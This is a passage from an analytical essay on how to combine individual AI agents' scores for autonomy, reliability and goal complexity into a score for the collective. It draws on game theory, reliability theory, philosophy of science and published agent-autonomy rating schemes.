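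Game theorists call a game additive if the value of every group is the sum of what its members achieve alone. *A Measure of Synergy in Coalitions* (Rahwan, Michalak and Wooldridge, 2014) illustrates this with a classroom in which each pupil ignores the rest of the group and works exactly as he or she would alone. Additivity is a severe restriction for AI agents, since developers usually connect them so that they will respond to one another. The additive rule is most accurate for agents that barely form a collective, such as a hundred copies of a program working through separate piles of invoices.

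The four dimensions rarely meet all three conditions. Autonomy and goal complexity levels fail the first. Planning horizon in hours meets it, but agents may depend on one another's work, and a group that votes on each step can extend its horizon for reasons unrelated to adding hours. Some measures of impact, such as separate budgets, do add up, but permissions that are dangerous only in combination do not.

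### Splitting and regrouping

A good rule should also give the same score wherever the assessor draws the boundary between agents. Suppose an agent at autonomy level 3 works beside one at level 1. The developer then splits the first agent into two, both still at level 3, without changing what the software does or how closely people watch it.

| Rule | Before the split (3, 1) | After the split (3, 3, 1) |
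|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 2 | 2.33 |
| Sum | 4 | 7 |
| Sum plus half a point per pair | 4.5 | 8.5 |

The sum does badly here because the split copied a level. When a split divides a quantity, the sum stays the same, as when an agent that handles 10 invoices an hour becomes two that handle 6 and 4. The last rule in the table, the superadditive formula from the software team, fails even then. It gives 10 before the split and 10.5 after, so a developer could raise a system's score just by dividing it into more agents. A defender of the formula could reply that the original agent's two halves were already cooperating, so its score of 10 should have included their bonus. But to apply that correction, the assessor would have to look inside every agent for parts that cooperate.

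Regrouping can change an average too, as it did for the software team, unless each group is weighted by its number of members. *Aggregation functions for decision making* (Marichal, 2009) calls a rule decomposable if regrouping doesn't change the result when each group's score is entered once per member, and associative if regrouping doesn't change the result even when each group's score is entered only once. The average is decomposable but not associative, while the sum, the minimum and the maximum are associative.

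The way an analyst groups subtasks can change an ALFUS score, because ALFUS averages scores up a hierarchy of tasks and gives every task a weight of 1. If an analyst lists three subtasks scoring 5, 1 and 1 directly under the mission, the mission scores 2.33. If the analyst groups the two easy subtasks under their own heading, that heading scores 1 and the mission scores 3, the average of 5 and 1. Huang and colleagues recognise that the method needs a consistent way to break down tasks, and that the same task may break down differently for systems with different capabilities.

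### What members can do only together

Superadditivity comes from cooperative game theory, where every group S that the players could form has a value v(S). *Shapley-like values without symmetry* (2018) defines it the same way as for aggregation rules, except that additive games also qualify. In game theory the group values are given, but an aggregation rule has to calculate a group's value from its members' scores, so adding a particular amount needs further justification.

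The best reason to add something for combination is that agents' abilities can complement each other. Suppose one agent can write programs but not run them, and another can run programs but not write them. If the task is to deliver the output of a new program, each agent is worth nothing alone, but together they can do it. Rahwan and colleagues give a more extreme numerical example, in which one player is worth 10, a second is worth 20 and the two together are worth 1,000,000. The average, maximum or sum of the two players' values would miss nearly all of the pair's value. A third player in the example adds nothing to any group, so a formula with a fixed bonus for every pair would overrate the groups that include that player.

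Like the sum, superadditive rules can give scores above 5, the top of the scale. Two agents at level 3 would need a joint score of at least 6, so the assessor would have to extend the scale and say what a 6 means, or switch to a quantity without an upper limit.

Some researchers assume superadditivity from the start. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats the assumption as harmless, because one can turn any game into a superadditive one. The method is to replace each group's value with the highest total it could reach by dividing into subgroups:

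v*(C) = the largest value of v(D₁) + v(D₂) + …, over all ways to divide C into D₁, D₂, …

For example, if a planner and a coder produce 4 and 3 units of work alone but only 5 together, the new value of the pair is 7, because they could always work separately. This is reasonable for a group whose members can notice when cooperation reduces their output and stop cooperating. But in many AI collectives, a developer has fixed the pipeline and every job must pass through all of it, so the correct value for such a pair is 5.

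The argument given for the assumption can also be too weak to support it. *Improving Network Threat Detection by Knowledge Graph* (2025) models three language-model agents, which build a graph, classify threats and interpret the results. It assumes that an agent adds more value when it joins a larger group, a condition that implies superadditivity. It justifies this by saying that all three agents together detect more than any subset of them, but that could also be true with diminishing returns. Suppose each agent is worth 10 alone, any pair is worth 15 and all three are worth 18. The full team is worth more than any subset, but each new agent adds less than the one before, and a pair is worth less than the sum of its members.

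### Measuring synergy

The obvious measure of synergy is the surplus, which is the group's value minus what its members achieve alone. Rahwan and colleagues object that this attributes the whole difference to the group. A student who excels alone but is anxious around others will lower the surplus of every group they join, and it seems unfair to blame each group for that. They propose comparing a group's value with a norm that reflects how its members do across all possible groups.

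In one of their illustrations, two groups of three students both earn a grade of 70. The first three are shy and usually contribute little, but they are friends and bring out the best in one another. The other three usually do very well, but argue constantly when working together. The synergy is positive in the first group and negative in the second. In the million-unit example, their formula gives the pair a synergy of 499,985. This is less than the pair's surplus of 999,970 because each player's norm already includes some of what it achieves with the other.

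An assessor cannot use this measure to predict a collective's score, because the formula needs that score as an input, along with the value of every smaller group. With four agents, that makes 15 values in total. The measure is useful for diagnosing problems after testing, for example to find out whether a disappointing team has a weak member or a bad combination of members.

Psychologists use simpler standards. In *In Search of Synergy in Small Group Performance* (2010), James Larson defines weak synergy as a group doing better than its typical member would alone, and strong synergy as a group doing better than its best member would alone. Even strong synergy is a weaker condition than superadditivity. Two agents that score 50 and 40 alone and 60 together show strong synergy, but their joint score is well below the sum of 90.

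### The cost of coordination

Working together takes effort and creates new ways to fail, so a whole can also be worth less than its parts. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this loss on 32 kinds of puzzle that a single language model could usually solve when it had all the information. They gave each of two agents half the information, which was not enough to determine the answer, and let them exchange messages. When both agents were copies of the same model, the weakest of the 11 models lost roughly half of their solo success. The loss was steadily smaller for more capable models, so it may well be smaller for newer ones.

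They also tried three mixed pairs, each with OpenAI's small gpt-4.1-nano as the weaker partner. The scores run from 0 to 1, and the last column gives the scores for both orders, since either model could take the first role.

| Stronger model | Stronger model's score | gpt-4.1-nano's score | Mixed pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.869 | 0.352 | 0.731 and 0.732 |
| GPT-5 | 0.932 | 0.352 | 0.706 and 0.756 |
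| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.802 | 0.352 | 0.718 and 0.728 |

Every mixed pair scored above the average of its two members' scores and below the higher of the two. In Larson's terms, that would be weak synergy without strong synergy. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because Sun and colleagues describe the single-model scores in one place as solo scores and in another as the scores of two copies working together. They present the mixed pairs as evidence that the pattern exists, not as an estimate of its size, and all their evidence comes from pairs and artificial puzzles.

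The design also favours the single agent. A single agent that held both halves could in principle copy anything the pair does, and Sun and colleagues prove that the ideal single agent never does worse. But if we score each member with only the half it holds, the experiment looks like a case for superadditivity, because neither member could work out the answer alone and together they often did. Whether the pair is worth more or less than its members therefore depends on what information each member had when it was "assessed alone". For a real collective, the sensible baseline is each member with the data and tools it will have in deployment. If one agent could have all the data and tools, the developer can choose between one agent and two, and the losses from coordination are a reason to choose one. If privacy rules or separate owners keep the information apart, the developer doesn't have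 that choice.

Much of the loss came from the way the agents talked. They made claims that neither half of the puzzle supported, failed to ask for missing facts, didn't combine what they knew, or accepted an answer without checking it. Telling the agents to avoid all four habits recovered about 38% of the loss, plus or minus 14 percentage points. So the same two copies of a model, with the same solo score, did better or worse depending on how the developer told them to cooperate.

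*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports a case in which the full group of agents covered more capabilities than smaller groups but was worth less per head because of coordination overhead. Superadditivity can still hold when value per head falls. For example, if one pair is worth 10, another pair is worth 2 and all four agents together are worth 14, the full group exceeds the pairs' total of 12, but its value per head is 3.5, against 5 for the better pair.

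### The ceiling that unanimity sets

Anyone who wants to credit a collective with more than its best member has to give up a condition that seems almost too obvious to question. Suppose that a rule never falls when a member improves, and that it satisfies unanimity, so a team whose members all score c also scores c. Let m be the lowest member score and M the highest. Now raise every member to M. No member has got worse, so the collective's score cannot have fallen:

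X(x₁, …, xₙ) ≤ X(M, …, M) = M

The equality on the right is unanimity. In the same way, lowering every member to m cannot raise the score:

X(x₁, …, xₙ) ≥ X(m, …, m) = m

The collective's score therefore always lies between its lowest and highest member scores, for any number of members and any formula. The result is well known in mathematics, and both *Weakly monotone averaging functions* (2014) and *On the formal definition of average function for interval data* (2026) state it. Marichal traces the idea of a mean as a value between the extremes to Cauchy in 1821.

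The proof rules out strong synergy for a very large class of rules, so anyone defending synergy has to reject one of the proof's premises. One option is to let the team's score fall when a member improves. Marichal quotes an old example of a rule that satisfies unanimity but can exceed the maximum. The rule takes the last member's score and adds its lead over each of the other scores. For scores of 2, 2 and 4, this gives 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. If the first member improves from 2 to 3, the total drops to 7, so a developer could raise the team's score by making any agent except the last one worse.

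A system's score can sometimes reasonably fall when one member improves, since a better planner could write tickets that the coder no longer understands. *On the formal definition of average function for interval data* includes a rule for two scores between 0 and 1 that would suit partners who work well only with their equals. The rule gives the higher score if both are in the same half of the scale and the lower score otherwise. If the first member scores 0.3, raising the second from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the result from 0.5 to 0.3. But the result never exceeds the higher of the two scores, so the rule doesn't help the defender of synergy.

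The more natural option is to give up unanimity, at least in part. Marichal describes a weaker condition that applies only at the ends of the scale. Under it, the collective has the lowest possible score if every member does, and the highest if every member does. The chance that at least one of several independent attempts succeeds meets this condition. It is 0 if every agent always fails and 1 if every agent always succeeds, but in between it is higher than the best member's chance of success. Kremer's product also meets the condition, but in between it is lower than the weakest member's score. Neither formula works on ordinal levels.

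Abandoning unanimity is easier to justify for some dimensions than for others. Few people would object in the case of separate budgets, which plainly add up. For autonomy, the assessor would have to explain how four agents that each need a person's input on critical decisions make up a team that needs less. There may be an explanation, such as that the agents now answer one another's questions, but it would depend on how the agents are connected, and a list of member scores doesn't include that information.

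### Giving every group a weight

A more flexible kind of average can represent interactions without breaking either condition. Marichal presents the Choquet integral as a way to extend weighted averages to attributes that interact. Instead of a weight for each member, it uses a weight g for each group of members. In the normalised version, the empty group has weight 0, the full team has weight 1, and adding a member to a group never lowers its weight. Sort the four scores from lowest to highest as x₍₁₎ to x₍₄₎. The team's score is then

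X = x₍₁₎ + (x₍₂₎ − x₍₁₎) × g(top three) + (x₍₃₎ − x₍₂₎) × g(top two) + (x₍₄₎ − x₍₃₎) × g(top one)

where "top two", for example, means the two members with the highest scores. The team gets full credit for the level that all its members reach. Each further step counts only in proportion to the weight of the group that reaches it.

The software team scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, so every step has size 1. Suppose the members don't interact, and the planner and coder have weights of 0.2 each and the tester and deployer 0.3 each. The weight of a group is then the sum of its members' weights, and X = 1 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 2.3, the same as the ordinary weighted average. Now suppose the planner and coder complement each other, so their joint weight is 0.7, and adding the tester brings it to 0.9. The score rises to 1 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 2.8. If the planner and coder duplicated each other's work instead,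 their joint weight could be as low as 0.2, which would reduce the score.

This improves on an ordinary average, but the team still cannot score higher than its best member. If all members have the same score, every step is zero and the team gets that score, so unanimity holds. The team's score also never falls when a member improves, so the proof applies. Even if every group had the highest possible weight of 1, the software team would get 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, the planner's own score. The complementarity between the planner and coder can therefore only move the team's score closer to the planner's. An assessor could remove this limit by giving the full team a weight of 1.5 and multiplying the lowest score by it, in which case four agents at level 2 would get 3. The assessor would then have to justify the 1.5, and the formula gives no basis for choosing it.

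The formula uses differences between scores, so it also requires more than an ordinal scale. If every group has a weight of 0 or 1, the formula becomes one of the nested minimums and maximums that remain valid when the scores are relabelled, and the weights show which groups are sufficient for the job.

This flexibility requires many weights. A team of n members has 2ⁿ possible groups, each with its own weight. Two weights are fixed in advance, so the assessor must choose the other 2ⁿ − 2, which is 14 for four members and 1,048,574 for twenty. If only pairs interact, n(n + 1)/2 − 1 numbers are enough, which is 9 for four members and 209 for twenty, but then the formula cannot represent a combination that needs three agents at once.

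The assessor also needs evidence for the weights. The most direct way to get it is to test the groups, but a team of four could require up to 14 tests of incomplete teams to calculate a score that one test of the full team would measure directly. The effort makes more sense when a developer keeps the same arrangement for a long time and often swaps in new models, because the assessor could reuse the weights as long as the new models interact in the same way as the old ones.

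## The view that no function of member scores is enough

The argument for the structural view starts with two collectives whose members have the same scores, x₁ to xₙ, but whose own true scores, Y and Z, differ. An aggregation rule F takes only the member scores as input, so it gives both collectives the same result, F(x₁, …, xₙ). That result can't equal both Y and Z, so F is wrong about at least one of them. This holds for any F, including an average, a formula with a thousand constants, a lookup table, or a rule that weights the planner's score differently from the coder's.

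If the scores are numbers, F must also be off by at least half the distance between Y and Z in one of the two cases, because no number is closer than that to both.

The logic is hard to fault, so the dispute is over whether such pairs exist and how much their scores differ. They are easy to construct for reliability. Suppose three agents each succeed 90% of the time and fail independently.

| What the job needs | Chance that the collective succeeds |
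|---|---|
| All three agents | 0.9³ = 0.729 |
| Any two of them | 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972 |
| Any one of them | 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999 |

All three member scores are 0.9 in every row. The best single answer for the top and bottom rows is 0.864, which is off by 0.135 for each. The rows can differ by as little as one setting in the connecting code. For example, three agents might each check a valid payment and approve it 90% of the time, and the code might release the payment after three, two or one approvals, depending on that setting.

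The gap also appears when the job stays the same, so the differences between these three jobs, and Steiner's point that different tasks need different rules, don't fully explain it. *Multistate Reliability Models* (El-Neweihi and Proschan, 1978), a survey of reliability theory, gives a mathematical form of design engineers' long-used principle that a spare for each component is better than a spare for the whole system. Suppose a developer has two coders and two testers, each with a reliability of 0.9, and a job needs one working coder and one working tester. If the developer builds two separate pipelines, each works with probability 0.81, and at least one works with probability 1 − 0.19² ≈ 0.964. If either tester can take work from either coder, the probability that the system can do the job is 0.99² ≈ 0.980. The agents and the job are the same in both designs, but the second fails only a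 little over half as often.

Using the minimum for pipelines and the maximum for groups with backups doesn't avoid the argument either, because the choice of rule then depends on the system's structure as well as the member scores. Steiner and Hirshleifer both choose the rule according to the situation, so neither account conflicts with the structural view.

### Listing the sets that suffice

Reliability theory offers a repair that keeps the member scores and adds a description of the structure. Barlow and Wu (1978), in *Coherent Systems with Multi-State Components*, define the state of a system as the state of the worst component in the best "min path". A min path is a set of components that is enough to make the system work, with none to spare. If P₁, P₂, …, Pᵣ are all such sets of agents, the collective's score is

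X = max(min of the scores in P₁, min of the scores in P₂, …, min of the scores in Pᵣ)

The assessor lists the sets of members that suffice, finds the lowest score in each set and takes the highest of those. For the software team's autonomy scores (planner 4, coder 3, tester 2, deployer 1), the formula gives these results under four possible structures:

| Who can do the job | Sufficient sets | Score |
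|---|---|---|
| Only all four together | One set of four | 1, the minimum |
| Any one member | Four sets of one | 4, the maximum |
| Any two members | Six pairs | 3, the second-highest score |
| The planner with either the coder or the tester | {planner, coder}, {planner, tester} | 3 |

The weakest-link and maximum rules are therefore special cases of one formula. The last row gives the same result as the nested rule min(planner, max(coder, tester)), and the list of sets shows why that nesting is right for this job. The formula also works on ordinal levels because it uses only minimums and maximums.

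Barlow and Wu give an equivalent definition, in which the system's score is that of the best component in the worst "min cut". A min cut is a set of members whose failure stops the system, with no unnecessary members. In the last row of the table, the cuts are {planner} and {coder, tester}. Their highest scores are 4 and 3, so the system again scores 3. This version may be easier for an assessor who knows which members could block the work but not every way of getting it done.

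The list can be long. If any k of n members suffice, it has one set for every way of choosing k members, as *Reliability Block Diagram (RDB)* points out. For five members out of ten, that is 252 sets. In this symmetrical case the assessor can skip the list, because the formula always gives the kth-highest score.

Like other rules built from minimums and maximums, the formula can't give a collective a higher score than its best member, even if the list is correct. El-Neweihi and Proschan prove that the same limit holds for a broader class of systems, and unanimity is one of their axioms.

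The repair also has to be applied job by job. The formula is correct for a single job, on which each agent scores 1 for success or 0 for failure. For three agents with reliabilities of 0.9, an assessor who applies it to each job and then averages the results gets 0.729 if the job needs all three agents, 0.972 if it needs two and 0.999 if it needs one. Putting the reliabilities directly into the formula gives 0.9 in all three cases.

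The same is true of levels. Suppose two agents each work at level 3 on 80% of jobs and at level 1 on the rest, independently of each other. If a job requires both agents, the pair works at level 3 only 64% of the time. If either one suffices, it does so 96% of the time. An assessor who recorded each agent's usual level as 3 would give the pair a 3 in both cases. The repair therefore requires data on how often each member works at each level, which an ordinary member score doesn't include.

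Shinmori, Hagihara and colleagues (1989) identified another restriction, that the same sets of agents must suffice at every level, which many jobs don't meet. For example, either of two agents might be able to process a routine invoice, which needs level 1, while a disputed invoice needs both agents at level 2. If one agent is at level 2 and the other at level 0, the pair can still process routine invoices, so it should score 1. The formula gives 2 if it treats either agent as sufficient and 0 if it requires both.

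The ceiling does not apply to some models in the survey. In one, each component either works or fails, while the system can have many levels of performance. By analogy, a collective could have a level that none of its members has alone. But the assessor then needs a table of the system's level for each combination of working and failed members, not just a list of sufficient sets. That table has 16 entries for four members and more than a million for twenty.

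### When a whole is only the sum of its parts

Philosophers of science have studied a more general form of this problem. Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, asks when a property of a system is a mere aggregate of its parts' properties. He gives four conditions, each relative to a particular way of dividing the system into parts:

- the property stays the same if we rearrange the parts or exchange them for equivalent ones;
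- adding or removing parts changes only the amount of the property;
- the property stays the same if we take the system apart and regroup the pieces;
- the parts neither help nor hinder one another in producing the property.

Wimsatt concedes that the conditions may overlap. Very few properties meet all four, and mass is the only one in his table of examples that does. Volume does not, because a solution of salt in water can take up less space than the water did alone.

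One of Wimsatt's examples, about amplifiers, is especially relevant to aggregation rules. In a chain, each amplifier multiplies the signal from the one before, so the total amplification is the product of the individual ones. Amplifications of 2, 3, 4 and 5 give a total of 120 in any order, because every order is still a chain. Wimsatt points out that the total can depend on the arrangement in networks that combine chains with parallel branches. For instance, if the same amplifiers form two chains of two and the chains' outputs are added, the total could be 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 = 26. If the amplifiers of 3 and 5 trade places, it is 2 × 5 + 4 × 3 = 22.

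Kremer's product has the same hidden condition, since it assumes every task is essential. Wimsatt thinks such oversights are almost the norm in the analysis of complex systems. An assessor whose rule has worked on thirty collectives should therefore check whether all thirty had the same design.

The software team's autonomy fails the first condition. If the coder and the deployer swap positions, the member scores are still 4, 3, 2 and 1. But now the agent that releases software does most of its work alone, and a human directly oversees the agent that writes code. A rule that treats all members alike gives the team the same score before and after the swap. A rule that weights each position separately could give a different score, but its weights would then partly describe the team's structure.

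Wimsatt builds on the work of the biologist Richard Levins, who distinguished aggregates from "composed" systems, such as an engineer's circuit. We can learn everything about each part of a composed system by studying it in isolation, but what the system does depends on how the parts fit together. Member scores for such a system are accurate but omit how the members fit together. Levins also described "evolved" systems, whose parts developed together and may be hard even to separate.

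Collectives of language-model agents don't fit neatly into either category. A developer assembles them like a circuit, but a message from one agent can change what another tries to do, whereas the parts of Levins's composed systems don't change how the others respond. An agent's solo score may therefore be inaccurate, as well as incomplete, as a measure of its behaviour in the group.

Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, argues that a property can depend on how a system is organised and still be explained in terms of its parts. *Parts and wholes*, an essay on levels of explanation in neuroscience, describes a thought experiment in which someone rearranges the cells of a hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, into a bust of the Dalai Lama. The mass would stay the same, but the cells would no longer process information. The structural view requires only that the collective's score depend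 on organisation in this way, and it allows an assessor to calculate that score from the members and their arrangement together.

### Votes and links

In some votes, the members' views on a question do not settle the group's view on it. Suppose three agents must decide whether to ship a release, and all agree that they should ship it only if the code is sound and the customer has asked for the change.

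| | Is the code sound? | Did the customer ask? | Ship it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each condition, but a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The team can stay consistent by voting on the two conditions and deriving the decision from the results. It then ships the release even though two of its three members wouldn't.

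If only Agent 3 changes, and now thinks the code is sound but the customer didn't ask, its answer on shipping is still no. The members' answers on shipping are therefore still yes, no and no. But most members now think the customer didn't ask, so the team doesn't ship. The two teams have the same answers on shipping but reach different decisions, so no function of those answers could be right about both teams.

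The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit show more generally that, for a group to be rational, its judgement on a proposition must generally depend on its members' judgements across many propositions, not on that proposition alone. In *Group Agency* (2011), they use the theory of judgement aggregation to argue that groups can be agents in a sense that does not reduce to their members. Alexander and Morley reply in *Accounting for groups* (2021) that the axioms behind this argument do not naturally describe real groups. The release example doesn't depend on those axioms, since it only involves counting votes.

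The result applies to agenticness only by analogy, with dimensions in place of propositions, and it only partly supports the structural view. List and Pettit still let the group's judgement on a proposition depend on its members' judgements, provided that we consider their judgements on every proposition. The corresponding advice would be to rate the collective on one dimension using its members' scores on all dimensions.

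Still, the members' complete views aren't enough to predict what the team does without the voting procedure. The original team ships the release if it votes on the conditions but not if it votes directly on shipping, even though the agents' views are the same in both cases. In an AI collective, that procedure would usually be in the code that connects the agents.

Game theorists can include the links between members when they calculate a group's value. In *Graphs and Cooperation in Games* (1977), the economist Roger Myerson represented players as points on a graph, with links between those who can cooperate directly. A group's value is then the sum of the values of its connected parts. For instance, the agent that writes programs and the agent that runs them, from the earlier example, might be worth 1 together and 0 apart. A third agent only carries messages and would add nothing if the other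 two could communicate directly. If they are linked only to the messenger, they are worth 0 without it and 1 with it. Removing either link returns the value of the group of three to 0.

An assessor who dropped the messenger because it scored zero would therefore drop a member the system needs. But Myerson's method takes the value of every connected group as an input, so the assessor still has to find those values. Its links also have no direction, whereas an AI agent may be able to send work to another that can't send anything back.

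### Scoring the composed system

Some researchers rate the whole system without scoring its members. Händler (2023), in *Balancing Autonomy and Alignment*, proposed an early scheme for systems built from several language-model agents. It covers 12 aspects of a system's architecture, such as how it divides up goals and how its agents collaborate. Each aspect gets one of three levels of autonomy (static, adaptive or self-organising) and one of three levels of alignment with the user's aims. Händler used the scheme to compare seven systems, including AutoGPT.

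*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) includes the clearest case of a collective rated higher than its rated members. It describes how ExxonMobil rates what an AI system can do, from C1 to C5, and what the company allows it to do, from A1 to A5. At C3, an agent can complete tasks that a human defines, as a junior operator would. At C4, it can plan and complete an open-ended workflow from a goal alone. These capability levels resemble goal complexity more than autonomy, since they don't depend on how closely anyone supervises the system.

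The first of Zheng and colleagues' two examples is a system that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. When a user requests this, a supervisor agent calls specialised sub-agents in turn, each rated C3. The first detects gaps, the second reads logs to diagnose the cause, and the third starts a repair job. Zheng and colleagues rate the composed system C4 because it breaks a goal into subtasks, coordinates several agents and combines their results. They conclude that assessors should rate the composed system and not its components in isolation.

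If the sub-agents were the only members, this would be a counterexample to unanimity, and the minimum, maximum and average would all give 3 instead of 4. But the supervisor is also a member, and Zheng and colleagues don't rate it separately. If it would be C4 by itself, the maximum rule gives the right answer.

Whether the supervisor would be C4 depends on what "by itself" means. Without any sub-agents, it might plan a repair but couldn't carry it out, so it would not meet the definition of C4, and the system would score higher than all of its members. If the supervisor keeps the sub-agents as tools, it may well be C4. The maximum rule then holds, but it saves no work, because the assessor has tested the whole system and called the result a member score.

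The second example is a system that helps engineers run oil and gas fields. It also has a supervisor that passes requests to specialised sub-agents, which do tasks such as querying databases, reading equipment drawings and calculating equipment sizes. Zheng and colleagues rate this system C3, with some emerging signs of C4. Its supervisor follows an established workflow and sends each query to a single sub-agent, whereas the data-repair supervisor uses several in sequence to reach one goal.

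The two systems have similar wiring diagrams, with a supervisor in the middle and specialists around it, but different ratings. The diagram shows that the supervisor can reach every specialist, but not whether it will use one link per request or several in sequence. This supports a broad structural view, in which it matters how the members are directed as well as how they are connected, and counts against scoring by topology alone.

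The two cases are fairly weak evidence. The company's staff rated its own systems by judgement, and there is no measure of whether other raters would agree. Zheng and colleagues also define agentic AI partly by behaviour that no single component explains, so their advice to rate the composed system follows largely from their definition. They don't rate the second system's sub-agents, so the pair isn't a strict case of equal member scores.

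Another approach is to rate the connecting code. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, did this for ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for connecting language-model agents. They looked only at autonomy, in the sense of how far a system can carry out decisions without human oversight, and explicitly set broader notions such as agenticness aside. Three researchers read the code and gave each application a low, middle or high level of autonomy on five attributes:

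| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Access to both the internet and the host machine |
| Orchestration | A fixed sequence of interactions | Interactions with no set end |
| Human in the loop | Agents always consult the user | Agents never consult the user |
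| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs |

Much of this is visible in a few settings, such as the one that controls whether an agent waits for human input always, only before it stops, or never. The method doesn't require running the system, so it is inexpensive and avoids the risk of harm during a test. The raters' agreement was 0.64 overall, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It was highest for orchestration, at 0.67, and lowest for actions, at 0.30, partly because developers can add their own tools outside the framework.

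Two of the applications are nearly a real example of systems whose members have the same settings but whose scores differ. According to Cihon and colleagues, Dream Team, which develops software, and GraphRAG, which answers questions from data, each have one sub-agent that involves a human and others that work without one. Yet the raters gave Dream Team the highest level of autonomy for human involvement and GraphRAG the lowest, possibly because a human can be either a fallback or the main source of input, and the members' settings don't show which. The ratings may also be inconsistent, since the coding guide puts mixed settings at the middle level.

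Code inspection misses differences in the members' abilities that member scores would capture. If a developer replaces a weak model with a strong one and leaves the code alone, the code's rating stays the same, though the system may now be able to pursue much harder goals. The argument about equal member scores therefore applies to identical code too, and no function of the code alone can be right about both versions. Cihon and colleagues present their code inspection method as a complement to tests of capability, which seems right.

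### Can a rule be saved?

A defender of aggregation rules could propose scoring each member as it works within the system, instead of alone. This would help when agents change one another's behaviour. If the coder does better work because the planner writes clear tickets, the coder's score will include the improvement. But the three agents with a reliability of 0.9 don't affect one another, so each still scores 0.9 within the system, whether the job needs all three to succeed or only one. The same member scores therefore still fit two systems with different reliabilities.

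The assessor could instead score how often the outcome depends on each member. When the job needs all three agents, a given agent makes the difference if the other two succeed, which happens 81% of the time. When any two suffice, it makes the difference if exactly one of the others succeeds, which happens 18% of the time. When any one suffices, it makes the difference only if both others fail, which happens 1% of the time. These scores distinguish the three systems, but the assessor has to know each system's structure to calculate them. Scoring members within the system also usually means running the full system, so it may be easier to score the system itself.

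A more promising reply is to add topology as an input, which makes the rule F(x₁, …, xₙ, topology). Two collectives with equal member scores can then get different results if their links differ, as with the two ways of connecting coders and testers. The original argument still applies, however, when two collectives have the same member scores and links but different true scores. The payment system is such a case, because three agents send approvals to the same piece of code whether it waits for one approval or three.

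The rule could also take that threshold as an input, then the agents' instructions, and so on. Eventually the input would be a complete description of the system, and the rule would be a model of how the system works. Such a model would still be useful, since engineers regularly calculate a system's reliability from such models, often before they build it. The question is then how little of the system an assessor needs to describe. For independent agents that either succeed or fail, the list of sufficient sets and each agent's reliability are enough to calculate the system's reliability. Nobody has shown that an equally short description is enough for autonomy or goal complexity.

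Even if a rule must sometimes be wrong, we can estimate the size of its error. For three agents that each score 0.9, the worst error is at least 0.135. For ten such agents, the chance of success is 0.35 if the job needs all of them and almost 1 if it needs any one, so a single answer must be off by at least about 0.33 in one of the cases. The error is much smaller if the collectives have similar designs. A company that runs fifty pipelines of the same length and layout could fit a rule to ten of them and probably rate the other forty quite well.

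Coarse levels make approximation easier still. If everything above 0.95 counts as one level, a rule need not distinguish 0.972 from 0.999. The danger, as in Wimsatt's example of the amplifiers, is that a rule works under particular conditions and people later forget those conditions. Experiments are needed to show how well member scores predict the performance of real groups.

A defender could also give up on a single score and report a range. Among systems in which better members never hurt and every member matters, the worst arrangement needs every member to succeed and the best needs only one. Three independent agents at 0.9 therefore give a result between 0.729 and 0.999. El-Neweihi and Proschan report bounds of this kind for systems with many levels. The range depends only on the member scores, and the argument about equal scores doesn't refute it, because the range can contain both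 true values. It is valid but often too wide to be useful. For ten such agents, it runs from 0.35 to almost 1. It also fails for a system that performs worse when one of its members improves.

### What topology leaves out

Even an accurate diagram of who can send what to whom omits several things that affect the collective's score, most obviously the agents' instructions. In Sun and colleagues' two-agent puzzles, new instructions improved a pair's results although the link between the agents stayed the same. In the two ExxonMobil systems, a few lines in the supervisor's instructions could in principle account for the difference between sending a query to one specialist and chaining several together.

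Shared errors are harder to see, because they don't appear in the code or in tests of one agent at a time. Suppose again that each of three agents succeeds on 90% of jobs. In the middle column of this table, all three fail together on 5% of jobs, and their other failures are independent. The shared failures might happen because the agents run on the same model and it misreads the request.

| What the job needs | No shared failures | Half of each agent's failures shared | All failures shared |
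|---|---|---|---|
| All three agents | 0.729 | 0.808 | 0.9 |
| Any two of them | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.9 |
| Any one of them | 0.999 | 0.950 | 0.9 |

If the agents always fail on the same jobs, it makes no difference how many of them a job needs, and the minimum, maximum and average of their scores are all correct. Structure matters here only to the extent that the agents fail on different jobs. An assessor can measure this only by giving all the agents the same jobs and recording which agents fail on each one.

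Finally, the links may not exist until the system runs. AutoGen lets a developer fix the sequence of interactions in advance, but it also allows arrangements that change from run to run. One extension, AutoBuild, can let a system create sub-agents without limit to complete a task. Such a system has no full list of members to score beforehand, and a diagram of one run may not match the next. Cihon and colleagues also warn that one agent may talk to the user while many sub-agents work behind it without human input, so a diagram that includes a person can be misleading.

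An assessor can still check what the code permits. Cihon and colleagues test orchestration mainly by checking whether the developer has set a maximum number of rounds or automatic replies. Three of their ten applications had interactions with no set end. An assessor could rate the agents present at the start in those three, but the rating wouldn't cover any agents the system creates later.

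## Autonomy and where humans must approve

A person shown in a system's diagram may be able to stop only some of the agents' actions. This matters most for autonomy, which here means acting without human involvement.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rate an agent's autonomy by the role its user plays. They treat the level as a design decision because a developer can make the same model and tools work at any of five levels. Their running example is a request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy.

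| Level | User's role | What happens in the example |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search terms and summarises pages on request |
| L2 | Collaborator | The two split the work, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent does most of the work and asks the user for preferences and feedback |
| L4 | Approver | The agent stops only when it needs something like a password or a sign-off |
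| L5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report; the user can read its logs or switch it off |

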